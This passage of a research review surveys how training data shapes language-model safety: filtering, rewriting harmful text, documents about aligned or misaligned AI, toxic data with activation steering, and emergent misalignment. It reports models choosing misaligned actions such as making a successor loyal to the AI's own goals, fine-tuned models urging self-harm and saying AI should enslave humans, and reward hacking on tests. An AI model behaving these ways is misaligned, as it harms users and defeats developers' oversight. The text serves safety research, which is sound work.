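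Filters also remove a lot of harmless text. According to *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), one filter caught 98% of hazardous documents, but 56% of what it removed was harmless. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) lost less harmless text by filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. Filtering worked better on larger models, and in the largest it slowed the learning of medicine as much as a 7,000-fold cut in computing power would.

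### Rewriting harmful text

Filtering seems to work less well when the aim is to change how a model behaves. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web text from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful) and trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different versions of it. They had another language model rewrite text scored 1 to 3 to include an explanation of the dangers or the history. For example, the caption of a postcard showing a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains lynching to a child. They turned the worst text into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, and into articles on the ethics of such requests.

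Every model then had the same safety training, followed by brief fine-tuning on school maths problems. The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests after this fine-tuning.

| Pretraining text | Compliance |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Safest text only | 43.8% |
| With rewritten text added | 33.6% |
| With refusals added as well | 25.1% |
| With moral education added as well | 20.0% |

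Training only on the safest text made the models slightly worse. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model trained without harmful material can't learn how to respond to it. They also write that moral education brought the largest gain, but in their figures it brought the smallest, at 5.1 points.

Before training on the maths problems, the models all rarely complied, so testing them then would have missed the difference. The problems contained nothing harmful, yet training on them undid much of the safety training in the model pretrained on ordinary text. The protection from the better pretraining text survived at least this mild retraining. However, the refusal dialogues closely resemble the test, so part of the gain comes from direct examples of the tested behaviour.

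Timing also made a difference. In a further experiment, Maini and colleagues inserted a warning tag throughout unsafe text. When the model generated an answer, their software dropped continuations likely to lead to the tag. Compliance fell to about 8% when the tags were in the pretraining text, but was about 30% when they introduced the tags only in fine-tuning.

Maini and colleagues compare their method to bringing up a child, who first learns about violence and injustice in a protected setting. But they used the same mixture from the start of pretraining, so they didn't test gradual introduction. Sam, Goyal and colleagues tested this in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), using models of the same size. They began with safe text only and added the rewritten text and refusals after 0%, 20% or 60% of 600 billion tokens, or never.

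With ordinary text generation, the models that started on safety text 20% or 60% of the way through training were generally the safest, and the 20% start was best after fine-tuning on maths. With the warning tags, starting at the beginning was best. A later start also meant less safety text in total, so the experiment doesn't fully separate timing from amount. But the models with the most safety text were not always the safest, so amount alone can't explain the result.

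### Text about how AI systems behave

Web text contains many stories and articles about AI systems that deceive people or seize power. A model trained on this text might learn to predict such behaviour from an AI assistant, and then produce it when given that role. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Alignment Pretraining*, using models with 6.9 billion parameters trained on about 550 billion tokens.

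Their test had 4,174 questions, each offering an aligned action, which fits what the AI's developers intend, and a misaligned one. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. Tice and colleagues took 2,671 questions from articles and wrote thousands of synthetic documents about situations like the one in each question. They wrote none for the other 1,503, which came from textbooks. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action before post-training.

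| Pretraining text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| About 1% synthetic text on misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| About 1% synthetic text on aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Documents about well-behaved AI had by far the largest effect, and it extended to the textbook questions, so the models hadn't simply memorised the answers. The result doesn't show that the models would behave well in a long task, because a model could do well on this test just by predicting that an AI in a quiz picks the better-sounding option. Tice and colleagues also trained only one model on each version of the text.

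The effect persisted through post-training. When prompted to give helpful, honest and harmless answers, the model trained on the aligned documents chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Adding the documents late worked nearly as well as including them throughout pretraining. After post-training, the rate was 13.2% for a model that had seen them throughout and 15.2% for one that had seen them only in the last 1% of pretraining, with about a tenth as many synthetic tokens. This fits the practice of putting the best text at the end of pretraining.

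Later studies disagree about how long such effects last. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) summarises two of them. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, the effects tended to disappear when the model learned to reason, and there was no clear improvement on more realistic tests. But Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic found that training a model on documents about the principles they wanted it to follow improved its behaviour in new tasks, and the improvement could survive reinforcement learning.

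### Adding toxic text on purpose

Tice and colleagues found that, after post-training, the model that had seen extra documents about misaligned AI behaved better than the ordinary model, which seems backwards. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, had already found something similar with abusive language.

The researchers trained models with about a billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text, plus varying amounts from 4chan, an anonymous forum with many abusive posts. The share from 4chan ranged from 0% to 25%, and they trained two models at each level. They then tried several ways to make the models less toxic. One was steering, which means finding a direction in the model's internal activity that distinguishes toxic text from other text, and pushing the activity the other way as the model writes. The table gives the toxicity of the models'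 text on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Correction | Clean text only | 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| A request in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on instructions | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on preferred answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The 4chan text made the model more toxic without correction, but less toxic with any of the corrections. Strong steering also made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. Weak steering of the 4chan model did less of this damage than strong steering of the clean model, and still gave lower toxicity.

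Li and colleagues think a model needs enough examples of a concept to represent it separately from others. If $v_i$ is the direction for concept $i$, with length 1, they measure its entanglement by its closest overlap with any other concept:

$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

A direction's entanglement is 0 if it is at right angles to all the others, and 0.5 if it is 60 degrees from its nearest neighbour. When the direction for toxicity overlaps with the one for anger, for example, steering away from one also disturbs the other. In a tiny artificial model, adding data about a rare pattern lowered that pattern's entanglement. In the larger models, Li and colleagues found that simple classifiers detected toxicity more accurately from the internal activity of a model trained on 4chan than from that of a model trained without it.

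Steering worked best when 4chan text made up about 10% of the pretraining data, and larger shares reduced the benefit. Li and colleagues don't recommend that figure for other models. They did not vary when the 4chan text appeared in pretraining, or check whether the corrected models stayed less toxic after further training on other data.

### Documents against examples

Documents that describe good behaviour could also influence what a model learns from later examples. According to *Model Spec Midtraining*, two models with identical fine-tuning can end up with different values if they are first trained on different explanations of the behaviour. This resembles the experiments on question formation, in which the training examples fitted two rules and other text determined which one the model learned.

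Baines and colleagues built a version of this with an invented shipping business, in which a dispatcher assigns crews to voyages either by following a charter of fairness rules or by trying to minimise costs. They trained models on up to a billion tokens of documents about one kind of dispatcher, then fine-tuned them on 8,192 assignments in which both motives led to the same choice. In tests where the motives conflicted, a 110-billion-parameter model trained on documents about the charter followed it 90% of the time, while one trained on documents about profit chose the cheaper crew 92% of the time.

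They then replaced 164 of the assignments (2%) with ones that fitted only the opposite motive. The first model now followed the charter 13% of the time, and the second chose the cheaper crew 46% of the time. The first model still described and endorsed the charter when asked about it, so an interview would not have revealed the change.

Baines and colleagues take this as a sign that the documents' influence is brittle, but an ideal Bayesian learner might have switched too. 8,028 of the examples fit both motives equally well, so they would leave that learner's odds unchanged. If each of the other 164 were only 1.1 times as likely under the profit motive as under the other, together they would multiply the odds in favour of profit by $1.1^{164}$, or about 6 million. The result is still bad news for developers, because real fine-tuning data probably contains some examples that reward the wrong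 motive.

In a second experiment, the fine-tuning examples illustrated only five of the charter's seven clauses. In the largest model, training on documents about the charter raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53%. The gain was smaller when the documents described those two clauses without worked examples. Baines and colleagues trained most of their models only once and used public methods, which may be less effective than developers' own.

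### Emergent misalignment

A small set of training examples can also change a model's behaviour far more than intended. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o to write computer code with security holes. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, 2026) summarises the result: the model then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports that it encouraged users to harm themselves and stated that AI should enslave humans. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, and experts surveyed before publication had not expected it.

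Quanta Magazine (2025) reports that bad medical advice, risky financial advice and even encouragement of extreme sports had the same effect as insecure code, and at higher rates.

The examples of insecure code fit at least two rules, a narrow one (write insecure code) and a broad one (behave badly in general). Nothing in the examples requires the broad rule, so the model's tendency to learn it is an inductive bias. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo and colleagues (2026) showed that a model can learn the narrow rule if training also penalises it for departing from its original behaviour. Without that penalty, it learns the broad one. They found that the broad solution fits the training examples better, holds up better when the model is perturbed, and affects the model's predictions of pretraining text more.

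That last finding suggests that pretraining helps create the bias, so different pretraining text might prevent it, though so far it hasn't. Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AI did not protect their models from emergent misalignment. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, tried documents that presented reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a test to get a high score) as acceptable. They hoped that a model that later learned to cheat would not see itself as generally bad. The model did describe cheating more favourably, but it still became broadly misaligned after learning to cheat. Telling the model cheating was acceptable *while* it was learning to cheat prevented the broader misalignment.

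Screening the data may not help either, because Balcells Obeso and colleagues (October 2026) found that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned. But broad generalisation can also be useful. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded good behaviour in realistic situations and found improvements well beyond the subjects used in training.

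### Facts, rules and dispositions

O'Brien and colleagues suggest why removing text worked for biology but not for conduct. A specific scientific fact appears in only a few documents, and a model that never reads them is unlikely to guess it. A tendency to be rude or to comply with any request needs no special knowledge, and a model can learn it from almost anywhere in its training data. In this respect conduct is more like grammar. Models often learned a grammatical construction from related sentences after researchers had deleted every direct example.

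The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the filters removed very different amounts of text. O'Brien and colleagues' strictest filter removed 8% to 9% of all documents, including much harmless biology from which a model might have worked out the missing facts. The filters for questions and reflexives in the grammar experiments removed less than 0.3% of sentences. Deleting a further 2.5% of a corpus, chosen for its influence, did weaken the model's grasp of grammatical rules. Part of the contrast between facts and rules may therefore come from how much text the researchers removed.

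Tice and colleagues' results are a better test for conduct, because they also removed about 9% of their documents. This filtering helped much less than adding documents about well-behaved AI that amounted to about 1% of the corpus, so adding text seems to affect conduct more than removing it. The filtered model could still have learned about deception and self-preservation from text about people, which the filter left in place.
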